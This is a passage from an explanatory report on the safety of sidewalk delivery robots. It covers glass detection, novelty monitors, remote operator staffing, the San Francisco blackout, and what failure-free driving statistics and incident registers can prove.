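Popular Science describes video of the robot passing almost half of the shelter before suddenly turning into it. A robot that had detected the posts but not the glass might do this, because the inside of the shelter would look like open ground.

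Coco gave a different explanation for its crash. Carl Hansen, a vice president, said that dull weather had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had then chosen to steer around a shelter post by going through the shelter. Coco had recently announced a new visual positioning system, but the company told Popular Science that positioning had not caused the crash.

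Hansen also said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". This fits his account if the sensors worked as designed but the design couldn't cope with glass in dim light. The operator presumably saw the scene through the robot's cameras, so the operator probably also had trouble seeing the glass that the software missed. Glass in dim light may therefore have defeated both of the robot's backups, its other sensors and its operator.

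Serve responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters. It also updated their perception software and hardware, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looks clear. Both rules help because they don't depend on detecting the glass, and a slower robot also hits it with less force. But Serve's rule works only where the robot can identify a shelter, and neither rule covers glass doors, shop fronts or a newly installed café screen.

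### Sensing clean glass

A lidar pulse may pass through glass, bounce away at an angle or return too weakly to register, as Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard*. The lidar then measures the distance to the wall behind the pane, or detects nothing. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that lidar can detect glass reliably only at close range and nearly head-on. A camera mostly records whatever is behind the pane or reflected in it.

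Ultrasound is a useful alternative because glass reflects sound even when light passes through it. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that used ultrasound to fly among walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 mm thick, which a radar failed to detect. The drone succeeded in 17 of 22 runs. A shelter pane is hundreds of times thicker than the film, so the radar's failure doesn't mean it would miss a shelter.

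*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2025) combines ultrasound with a depth camera that times reflections of infrared light. Glass reflects most of this light away from the camera, which leaves an empty patch in the depth image. Where the light hits the pane at a right angle, it bounces straight back and produces a small bright spot. The software finds the spot, reads the distance to the glass from it, and fills the empty patch with a solid surface at that distance. The ultrasonic sensor gives a rough distance to the glass, so the software can ignore objects further away.

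The team tested the method indoors with a 280-gram drone, which a person carried in the tests with a single pane.

| Test | Glass detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, nothing behind the pane | 96% | 92% |
| Head-on, objects behind the pane | 80% | 92% |
| 5 degrees off, nothing behind | 83% | 86% |
| 5 degrees off, objects behind | 41% | 100% |
| Room with glass on half its sides | 79% | 97% |
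| Glass hallway | 62% | 83% |
| Floor with glass around a central area | 50% | 91% |

The method worked well in the easiest case, but when there were objects behind the glass, turning the drone 5 degrees halved the detection rate. Stickers on the glass and objects within 10 cm behind it also hid the bright spot. Bus shelters often have posters on their panes and people or a bench close behind them. The results are therefore promising for robots that drive straight at a clear pane, but they don't show that a sidewalk robot would detect most shelters. The team also did not test the method outdoors in daylight.

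Guo and colleagues tested a wheeled robot that maps glass using a camera and lidar. A vision model finds glass in the camera image, and the software uses lidar to locate the frame around it. The software then places a flat surface between parts of the frame, checks that the surface's angle fits the image, and removes the surface if later views contradict it. The tests covered 2.1 km, indoors and outdoors, by day and night. The map contained 89% of the glass within two metres of the robot, or 81% with smaller map cells.

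A competing method, MonoGlass3D, mapped 98% of the nearby glass but wrongly marked an average of 290 empty cells as obstacles, compared with 15 for GlassGuard. A robot using MonoGlass3D would avoid more panes but would often treat a clear path as blocked. GlassGuard takes about 0.7 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 5 mph travels 1.6 metres in that time. It also can't locate a pane if the camera misses the glass or the lidar misses its frame. Ultrasound would add a backup that fails under different conditions.

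### How a robot can notice an unfamiliar scene

A novelty detector receives the same images as the driving policy, or the policy's internal representation of them. It gives each scene a score that should rise as the scene becomes less like the training data. When the score passes a threshold, the robot can slow down, stop or call an operator.

Disagreement between models provides one such score. Engineers train several models on different random samples of the same recordings. The models tend to disagree more where they had few examples, so the variance of their outputs can indicate novelty, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains. Running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one, so it may be too slow on a small robot.

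Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image and reconstructs it. If it was trained only on ordinary scenes, a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unusual. However, powerful autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) builds the novelty score into the driving policy. During training, a penalty keeps the policy's internal representation of each image close to a standard bell curve unless departing from it helps the policy choose the right action. Unfamiliar images tend to produce representations far from that curve. Because the policy discards details it doesn't need for driving, the novelty score should respond more to a closed door than to an odd pattern on the floor.

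Engineers can set the threshold using conformal prediction. Suppose they record the highest score from each of 99 ordinary trips and use the 95th lowest of those scores as the threshold. If the next trip is also ordinary, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This works for any score, however its values are distributed.

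The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary trips but does not limit missed failures, and it holds only without distribution shift, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes. When a company moves its robots from a campus to a city centre, the old threshold may produce far more alarms.

A vision-language monitor uses a large model trained on images and text to judge whether a plan is dangerous. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave such models a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and asked them to label the path safe or unsafe. They then used conformal prediction to limit missed collisions to about 10%. This required thousands of images of plans that led to a collision. A simulator can supply that many, but a sidewalk fleet has too few collisions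 to do so.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested their detector on a four-legged robot, staging each type of failure 20 times. It detected every camera failure, every blocked path, and 90% of obstacles that suddenly moved close to the robot. The robot then backed up or turned away from the part of the image that had raised the score. If several attempts failed, it asked for help. With the better of two driving policies, the robot handled 17 of the 20 moving obstacles. It backs up by repeating its recent actions in reverse, which is risky on a sidewalk if someone is walking behind it.

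*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that combines a novelty score with the policy's uncertainty about what to do. The experiments mostly used robot arms. To measure uncertainty, the software generates many possible plans for the same scene and calculates how scattered they are. Uncertainty is fairly low when the plans form two tight groups, such as passing a lamp post on the left or the right, and high when they spread in all directions.

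| Monitor | Failures or unsafe plans detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, alarm only if both signals are high | 91% | 35% of successful runs |
| Römer and colleagues, alarm if either signal is high | 100% | 95% of successful runs |
| Marques and colleagues, Qwen model alone | 4.6% | 0.3% of safe images |
| Marques and colleagues, Qwen after calibration | 89.6% | 51.8% of safe images |
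| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos model alone | 39.1% | 1.9% of safe images |
| Marques and colleagues, Cosmos after calibration | 88.4% | 44.5% of safe images |

The calibrated vision-language monitors caught most of the dangerous plans but also raised alarms on about half of the safe ones. At one check a second, a car on a safe street would get an alarm about every two seconds. A robot can't stop that often, but it could slow down a little at each alarm.

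In Römer and colleagues' work, the 35% figure comes from a type of threshold without a conformal guarantee. Thresholds with the guarantee produced false alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs, still above the 1% to 10% the team had set. Some of the successful runs took place in unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Novelty is therefore an imperfect sign of danger, since a robot that has never encountered a sofa may still drive around one without difficulty.

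Some detectors perform much better. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports a detector for a mobile robot that caught 95% of unusual cases while correctly passing 94% of normal ones. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), on autonomous boats, reports 100% detection with about 4% false alarms. But that test was small and used hazards edited into photographs, which may be easier to spot than real ones. The boat's monitor also runs only once every one to two seconds, and a sidewalk robot at 5 mph travels 2.2 to 4.5 metres in that time. This rate is fast enough to notice a closed street but too slow for a running child.

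Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If one trip in 1,000 leads to a failure, a detector that catches 91% of failures and raises false alarms on 35% of the other trips raises about 385 alarms for each failure it catches. With 95% detection and a 6% false alarm rate, it still raises about 64.

### Why a confident error passes unnoticed

Many novelty detectors rely on the model's confidence, but a model can be confidently wrong about something it has never encountered. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs. Its confidence measures which label fits better, not whether either label fits. If an aeroplane shares a feature with dogs that cats lack, the model may label it a dog with high confidence.

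The team tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors that relied on the models' confidence also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Measuring distance in a model's internal features didn't solve the problem. A model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had not learned features that separate dogs from cats, so a distance score flagged dogs as unfamiliar barely better than chance.

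More training data can make novelty detectors that rely on disagreement between models less reliable, because the models become more certain and more alike and may then agree on an unfamiliar image. Engineers can add unusual images to the training set and teach the model to be uncertain about them, which helps with similar images but not with very different ones. In one test by Li and colleagues, this also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.

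Clean glass is especially hard for a novelty detector to catch because the image looks almost normal. If a camera sees an ordinary sidewalk through a pane, five models can all predict a clear path, and an autoencoder can reconstruct the scene almost perfectly. The detector then misses the glass for the same reason the driving policy does. It would be more useful if it also checked for conflicts between sensors, such as an ultrasonic echo from a place that looks empty to the camera.

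Monitors that raise an alarm when a driving model's written reasoning doesn't match its planned path have a similar weakness. If a model wrongly reasons that the road is clear and then plans to drive on, they can't detect the error because the reasoning and the plan match. In tests reported in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), some versions caught five or six of nine unsafe plans and raised 28 to 44 false alarms on 91 safe ones.

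### What remote operators can and can't do

A remote operator receives video, the robot's position and any alerts, and sends back an approval, a new route or direct steering commands. Operators can recognise a street festival or understand a police officer's gesture without special training data, but delay makes them much less useful in an emergency.

If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach a remote operator, the operator needs one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a robot at 5 mph travels 2.9 metres before it starts to respond. A child running at 3 m/s covers 3.9 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to brake for sudden hazards by itself.

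Network delay also varies, so a command to proceed may arrive after the scene has changed. Engineers can reduce this risk by tagging each command with the time of the image the operator was viewing. The robot then rejects any command based on an image more than, say, half a second old.

When the connection drops altogether, the robot needs a safe action it can take without an operator. Stopping may be reasonable on a wide sidewalk, but in a traffic lane or on a curb ramp the robot should usually continue to a place where it blocks nobody. It therefore has to detect which of these places it is in without remote help.

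A robot can lose its connection for the same reason it needs help. A festival crowd, for example, makes driving difficult and overloads the mobile network. If a robot needs help 1% of the time and has no connection 1% of the time, and the two are independent, they coincide 0.01% of the time. If it instead needs help for a tenth of the time it is disconnected, they coincide 0.1% of the time, ten times as often.

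Remote operators also have limited attention, and one who clears hundreds of harmless alarms for each real one will probably start to approve them quickly. An operator who joins only when the robot requests help has not seen what just happened, such as a child going behind a parked van. Replaying the last ten seconds would help but would delay the operator's response.

### How many operators a fleet needs

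Aaviksoo told ERR News that Starship can't monitor all its robots constantly. If all 3,000 robots ran at once and each operator watched ten, Starship would need 300 operators on duty. The robots instead connect to an office team when a safety concern or an incident requires it.

Responding to requests takes far fewer people. If 100 robots each ask for help once every two hours, operators receive 50 requests an hour. At two minutes each, these take 100 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep about 1.7 operators busy. Two operators could do the work, but requests arrive at random, so robots would often have to queue. The table shows the average wait under a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests are independent and vary widely in length.

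| Operators on duty | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 5 seconds |

On an ordinary day, four operators are each busy only 42% of the time. But if something makes every robot request help ten times as often, the work rises to 1,000 minutes per hour, enough to occupy about 17 operators full-time.

With only four operators on duty, the team can answer 120 requests an hour. Each robot now drives for an average of 12 minutes before it needs help again, so the team can keep only about 24 robots moving. The other 76 are waiting or getting help, and the average wait is about 36 minutes. Many of these robots will be stopped on sidewalks, at curb ramps or in the road.

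False alarms add to the ordinary workload. If each of the 100 robots makes one trip an hour and a novelty detector wrongly calls an operator on 35% of trips, the team gets 35 requests an hour on top of the original 50. A company that wants fewer calls can raise the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more failures.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped before intersections and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them.

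Waymo's cars were programmed to treat an intersection with a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that a car may also send a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but there was a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

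Waymo gave no figures for the number of requests, the staff on duty or the waiting times, so its account doesn't show how large the surge was. The account does suggest that the earlier arrangement had seemed adequate because Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages. The power cut was a common cause that led many cars to request help at once, while the number of people who could answer stayed limited.

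Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This information is useful because it doesn't depend on the car's cameras, and it should reduce how often cars ask remote operators to confirm their choices. But each confirmation removed is also one less chance for an operator to catch a mistake. Whether the change improves safety depends on how often operators used to reject the cars' choices, which Waymo didn't report.

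A blackout would cause a different problem for sidewalk robots. Drivers take turns at a four-way stop, but a driver who doesn't notice a knee-high robot won't give it a turn. The robot would have to wait for a long gap in traffic or request help at every dark crossing. The company could prepare by setting a limit on the queue of help requests. Once the queue reached that limit, the company would stop accepting orders and send robots to wait somewhere out of the way while most could still get there unaided.

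Sharing operators between cities would also help. Ten cities with 100 robots each normally keep about 17 operators busy in total. A tenfold surge in one city raises that to about 32, less than double, whereas a team serving only that city would face ten times its normal work. The benefit disappears if the surge affects every city at once, as it could after a faulty software update.

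## How much failure-free driving proves about rare events

After a Starship robot drove into the path of a bus in Tallinn, the company's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that its robots had successfully crossed the same junction more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Even 4,000 successful crossings are compatible with a fairly high failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of failing at every crossing, independently of the others. The chance of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n crossings without a failure would have a 5% chance. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when pn is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

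For 4,000 crossings, the limit is 3/4,000, or about one failure in 1,300 crossings. Before the collision, the record at the junction couldn't rule out a failure rate that high. If every junction had that rate, Starship would have more than 90 failures a day in its 125,000 daily crossings. But the limit is only an upper bound, and a true rate of one in a million would almost certainly have produced the same record.

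With one failure in about 4,000 crossings, the best single estimate of the failure rate is one in 4,000, and the 95% interval runs from about one in 158,000 to one in 720. At the upper end of that interval, 4,000 crossings would produce an average of 5.57 failures, with only a 2.5% chance of one or none. At the lower end, they would produce an average of 0.025, with only a 2.5% chance of any.

Even this wide interval is misleading, since people are looking at this junction only because a robot failed there. Suppose Starship's 200 million crossings were spread over 50,000 junctions, with 4,000 crossings each, and the true rate were one failure in 20 million crossings everywhere. About ten junctions would have had a failure, and the observed rate at each of them would be one in 4,000. An estimate for one junction means more if there is an independent reason to think that junction is unusual,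 such as the lit billboard behind the signals in Tallinn.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and similar, which the Tallinn crossings probably weren't. If a quarter of them took place after dark, only 1,000 were in conditions like those of the collision, and the limit for dark crossings was one in 333. If 40 robots made all the crossings, and a robot failed only if it had a faulty light sensor, the record amounts to 40 trials and can rule out only the possibility that more than about 7% of robots have the fault.

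What counts as a successful crossing also matters. A robot that crosses on red while the road is empty still reaches the other side, so it could be counted as a success. Unless Starship checked the signal at each crossing, its 4,000 successes put an upper bound on the rate of collisions but not on the rate of crossing on red, which could be much higher.

### Why total distance misleads for rare groups

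A company's total distance is even weaker evidence about how its robots handle people they seldom meet. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, and a city wants proof that robots fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of those encounters. By the rule of three, the company needs 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users without a failure, which requires about 30 million encounters in all.

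A company whose robots had completed a million encounters of all kinds without a failure could correctly claim an overall failure rate below three in a million. Only about 1,000 of those encounters would involve wheelchair users, so the limit for them would be three in 1,000. Even if the robots failed in one of every 500 encounters with wheelchair users, they would have a 13.5% chance of completing those 1,000 without a failure.

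The table uses the same assumption for three published distances, plus an assumed ten encounters with people per kilometre. The last column gives the limit if no encounter with a wheelchair user had gone wrong, which is the most each distance could prove.

| Distance | Encounters with wheelchair users | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starship, 24 million km | 240,000 | one in 80,000 |
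| Coco, 1 million miles | 16,000 | one in 5,300 |
| Coco and Serve in Chicago in 2025, 30,000 miles | 480 | one in 160 |

On these assumptions, Starship has driven far enough to support a strong claim about wheelchair users, but it would need to know how many of them its robots met and how each encounter ended. Totals of deliveries, kilometres and crossings don't include this information. The robots' own software can't count wheelchair users reliably either, because it leaves out anyone it failed to detect, and those people are at the greatest risk. It would be better for staff to watch a random sample of the video and count them.

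Combinations of conditions need far more driving. If a quarter of wheelchair encounters happen after dark and a tenth of those are on narrow sidewalks, the number of encounters needed rises from 30 million to 1.2 billion.

### What robotaxis have measured

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, made this argument well known. It uses a standard formula from reliability engineering, C = 1 − Rⁿ, where n is the number of miles driven without a failure and C is the resulting confidence that the chance of driving a mile without a failure is at least R. Setting C to 95% gives the rule of three.

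Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the failure rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it, because precision depends on the number of failures. After x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before cars go on sale. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they found that a few million miles without an injury would be enough to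 set an upper limit at the human injury rate.

Robotaxis have since driven the necessary distance, but they did it while carrying the public. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND example. It counts crashes that caused death or serious injury together, and its cars had 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. Its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

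In the latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined a shorter distance, 56.7 million miles, and found a statistically significant reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo (2025) gives the reduction as 92%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, was less conclusive about pedestrians. The researchers read Waymo's crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Only one involved a pedestrian. The estimated pedestrian crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate, but the 95% interval ran from 0.03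 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with anything from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase. For cyclists, based on three crashes, the estimated rate was slightly higher than for human drivers and just as uncertain.

Much of the difference comes from the human benchmark. Human drivers would have hit about four pedestrians over 50 million miles according to the IIHS figures, and about 17 according to Waymo's benchmark. Waymo adds an allowance for injuries not reported to police and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Applying the lower IIHS rate to 271.3 million miles gives about 23 expected crashes instead of 93. Waymo's seven crashes are still clearly fewer, since the 95% interval around that count ends at about 14. Waymo's cars therefore very probably injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but the reduction could be closer to 70% than 93%.

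These totals don't separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so a low average for pedestrians can't show whether the cars are equally safe around children. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

### Why the same method is hard to use on sidewalks

Deaths are a poor measure for sidewalk robots. A 35 kg machine at walking pace is much more likely to bruise someone, trip them or block their way than to kill them. These minor events happen more often, so they are easier to measure in principle. If a robot touched someone once every 10,000 km, a fleet would have the 96 events needed for a 20% margin of error after 960,000 km. However, people are also least likely to report minor events.

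Robotaxi companies in the United States must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When a reporter asked who collects reports about sidewalk robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested NHTSA. NHTSA replied that a slow robot that travels mostly on sidewalks isn't a motor vehicle under the law that governs the agency, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). The absence of these robots from federal crash data therefore isn't evidence that they are safe.

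Waymo's method would also miss some of the harm that sidewalk robots cause, because its comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. In Tallinn, the passengers fell because the bus braked. If the bus had stopped a metre short of the robot, they would still have fallen, but a contact rule would have excluded the event. The rule would also exclude a cyclist who swerves around a robot and falls.

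Choosing a human benchmark is also difficult, because nobody records how often pedestrians bump into one another. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argues that robots make cities safer because each robot trip replaces a car trip, according to GRASP Lab. If so, the comparison should be with cars, though many campus deliveries probably replace a walk. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about five crashes that injure pedestrians in 24 million km, the distance Starship's robots have driven. With so few expected, a few unrecorded robot injuries could reverse a comparison based on counts, although a car would usually injure the pedestrian more seriously.

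### Company figures

Company totals are the main source of exposure data for sidewalk robots, but they are imprecise. When Starship's fleet had 2,700 robots, estonia.ee gave its total as approximately 200 million crossings. The company gave about the same total when it had more than 3,000 robots. The fleet makes over 100,000 crossings a day, so a rounded total can leave out millions of them.

After a Coco robot broke a bus shelter in Chicago, Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations and safety, said it was the first collision "with a structure like this" in more than a million miles (*Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, Government Technology). The risk arises only when a robot passes a shelter, so the collision rate should be measured per pass rather than per mile. If robots passed a shelter once every ten miles, the record covers roughly 100,000 passes,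 and fewer in weather that hid the glass. A company can also call almost any accident the first of its kind by defining the kind narrowly enough.

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago sidewalks in 2025. If a handful means five, the rate is one incident per 6,000 miles, with a 95% interval from one per 2,600 to one per 18,500. This rate doesn't measure harm to pedestrians, because some of the incidents may have been attacks on robots, including three that somebody flipped over.

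The companies also see only part of what happens. A 33-year-old man told the Chicago Tribune that he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. Both accounts may be sincere, because an injury can be hard to see on a robot's video.

### Injuries that reach the press or the courts

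The most serious injury claims have become public through lawyers. A 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City says an Avride robot cut in front of his bicycle on 22 October 2025. He went over the handlebars and says he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone (이, 2026, *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*). A witness said he was thrown into the air. Avride confirmed an incident but declined to discuss it because of the legal proceedings.

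A parking attendant in Arizona, then 73, alleges that in September 2023 a Starship robot passed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* relies on her lawsuit and gives only her side. If the allegation is true, a Starship robot had already seriously injured someone during the company's millions of kilometres of driving, while the public record contained nothing about it.

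Such cases can show how robots hurt people, but they can't provide a rate, because courts and newspapers learn mainly of injuries bad enough to justify a lawsuit. Retellings can also distort the count. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. This may be the Jersey City cyclist listed in the wrong city, in which case anyone adding up entries would count him twice. Engadget places the cyclist in New Jersey but reports a broken shoulder. The OECD entry also says that no harm has occurred and that the article concerns humanoid robots.

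### Complaint lines and official registers

Complaints capture events that companies may not regard as failures. By May 2026, a Chicago petition against delivery robots had collected more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, the petition's organiser, Josh Robertson, described reports of collisions with people, pets and cyclists. CBS News reported that the most common theme was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk.

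The petition's entries far outnumber the companies' handful of incidents, but the two figures measure different things over different periods. People who dislike the robots are more likely to find the form, several people may report the same event, and entries require no proof. The petition is good evidence that obstruction is a common complaint, but it is a poor guide to how often robots hit people.

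In December 2025, Chicago added a category for robots to 311, its phone line for non-emergency city services. This gives residents a neutral place to complain about robots, but publicity affects how many do. Complaints could double after a video of a crash spreads, even if the robots drive as before. The line also receives more than two million requests a year, and an audit by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, *OIG Finds Lack of Clarity, Transparency in the 311 Request Process* (2026), found problems with how the city handles them.

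Pennsylvania has a stricter rule that requires companies to report incidents to the state's transportation department within 24 hours. In April 2026, an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind in Philadelphia and, by her account, came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch. Avride reported the incident to the state and described it as "minor contact" during a turn the robot had already begun. It was the first such incident in the state's records, although companies had tested delivery robots in Pittsburgh years earlier.

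Gordon-Washington spent about half a day making roughly ten phone calls to complain and follow up. She didn't know which agency tracks such complaints, and she worried about what Avride and Uber did with hers, if anything. Most people with a scratch wouldn't make that much effort. Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

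Estonia's official accident register listed no delivery robot accidents with human casualties when ERR News asked about it after the bus collision. Maria Pashkevich of the Transport Administration said such accidents may have happened without anyone telling the police. They could also be hard to find in insurance records. A passenger who falls on a bus can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of fault, so the injury would first appear as a bus claim, though the insurer may later seek the money from the robot's owner.

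Incomplete reporting weakens the limit given by the rule of three. If a register records only a tenth of injuries and shows none after n trips, the upper limit on the injury rate per trip is 30/n instead of 3/n. Even for cars, about a third of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police.

A city could estimate what share of incidents goes unrecorded by comparing two lists. Suppose a company lists 25 incidents, residents list 40, and ten appear on both. The residents' list includes ten of the company's 25, or 40%. If it includes the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. Serious incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes this estimate too low.

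Crash counts have to be divided by distance to show how often a fleet crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crashes of self-driving cars and human drivers without using mileage, so it can compare only the mix of crash types, which would stay the same if a fleet had half as many crashes of every type. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only robotaxi company to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. Cities that license sidewalk robots could require every company to report incidents and monthly distances in the same format.

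### Near misses as substitutes

Counting near misses, in which someone has to act suddenly to avoid a collision, gives results much faster. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends counting them for supervised self-driving cars, along with harsh braking and late manoeuvres that force other people to react.

Suppose a robot has a near miss every 100 km and one near miss in 1,000 ends in a collision. A fleet of 100 robots, each driving 30 km a day, would need about three days to measure its near-miss rate to within 20%, and almost nine years to measure its collision rate as precisely.

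Near misses can be used to estimate collision risk only if the ratio between near misses and collisions stays roughly constant. The ratio probably differs between groups, because a near miss often ends safely when the pedestrian jumps aside. If one near miss in 50 ends in a collision for people who can't jump aside, compared with an average of one in 1,000, the average ratio understates their risk 20-fold. A software update can also change the ratio. Smoother braking may eliminate hundreds of harmless near misses without preventing collisions with children the robot doesn't detect.

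The definition also has to suit sidewalks. The Northern Arizona campus study used a threshold from road traffic, which did not. A company could calibrate a better threshold against actual contacts, but only after it had recorded enough of them.

### Staged encounters and weighted simulation

Engineers can stage rare encounters instead of waiting for them to happen on the street. At two minutes each, 30,000 staged encounters with wheelchair users take 1,000 hours. Ten robots tested in parallel for eight hours a day would finish in about two weeks. On the street, robots would need 30 million encounters with pedestrians of all kinds to meet that many wheelchair users.

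A test with few participants lacks variety. If the company recruits ten wheelchair users for 3,000 encounters each, the sample still contains only ten people and ten chairs. Even if the robot never failed any of them, the test couldn't rule out that it regularly fails as many as a quarter of wheelchair users. Recruiting 300 people for 100 encounters each would give the same total and much better evidence. Participants in a test also expect the robot and may move more predictably than someone in a hurry.

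Simulation allows more variety, and importance sampling can turn its results into an estimate of the failure rate on real streets. The simulator makes a dangerous event much more common than it really is, then gives each resulting failure a smaller weight, equal to the event's real probability divided by its simulated probability.

For example, assume a toddler suddenly turns into the robot's path in one encounter in 100,000. If the simulator makes this happen in one encounter in ten, each collision gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or one in 10,000. Suppose the robot hits the toddler 50 times in 10,000 simulated encounters. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one collision in two million real encounters. With 50 collisions, the margin of error is about 28%. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million encounters to produce 50 collisions.

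That margin covers only random error. If toddlers turn this way in one encounter in 10,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Someone still has to measure how often the event happens on real sidewalks, although that takes far less driving than waiting for collisions. The simulated toddler also has to move like a real one and look like one to the robot's sensors. The estimate also leaves out any event that the simulator never generates, no matter how often it happens on the street.

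### Resetting the count after software changes

Failure-free driving is evidence about the software version that did the driving. Starship says its improvements after the Tallinn collision will be mainly in software, and Serve changed how its robots behave near bus shelters after its crash in Chicago. Strictly, the failure-free count should restart at zero after every change that could affect the result.

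Suppose Starship updates its software every four weeks. At 125,000 crossings a day, each version makes 3.5 million crossings, enough to set a useful upper limit on the failure rate across the whole fleet. The numbers are far smaller at a single junction. If the 4,000 crossings at the Tallinn junction took two years, each version made only about 150 of them, and no failures in 150 crossings would rule out only failure rates above one in 50.

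Discarding all earlier evidence after every change is often too strict, because a new lid lock doesn't change how a robot crosses a road. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new software and check whether it makes the same decisions. If it does, they have reason to keep most of the earlier evidence, perhaps by counting each old crossing as a fraction of a new one. With a weight of one quarter, 4,000 old crossings and 150 new ones count as 1,150, which gives an upper limit of about one failure in 380 crossings. Engineers have to judge what weight to use, and they can't learn from replay how people would have reacted if the robot had moved differently. A company can also use crash statistics only as a later check. Waymo uses a separate safety process to decide whether each software release is ready, then compares its crash record with human benchmarks to validate that process.

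Companies also have to treat failures and successes in the same way. After fixing the fault behind a collision, a company shouldn't drop that collision from its record while keeping the millions of clean kilometres before it, because the old software drove those kilometres too. A repair that changes the robot enough to make the collision irrelevant also makes much of the earlier clean driving irrelevant.

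## From pilot trials to wide deployment

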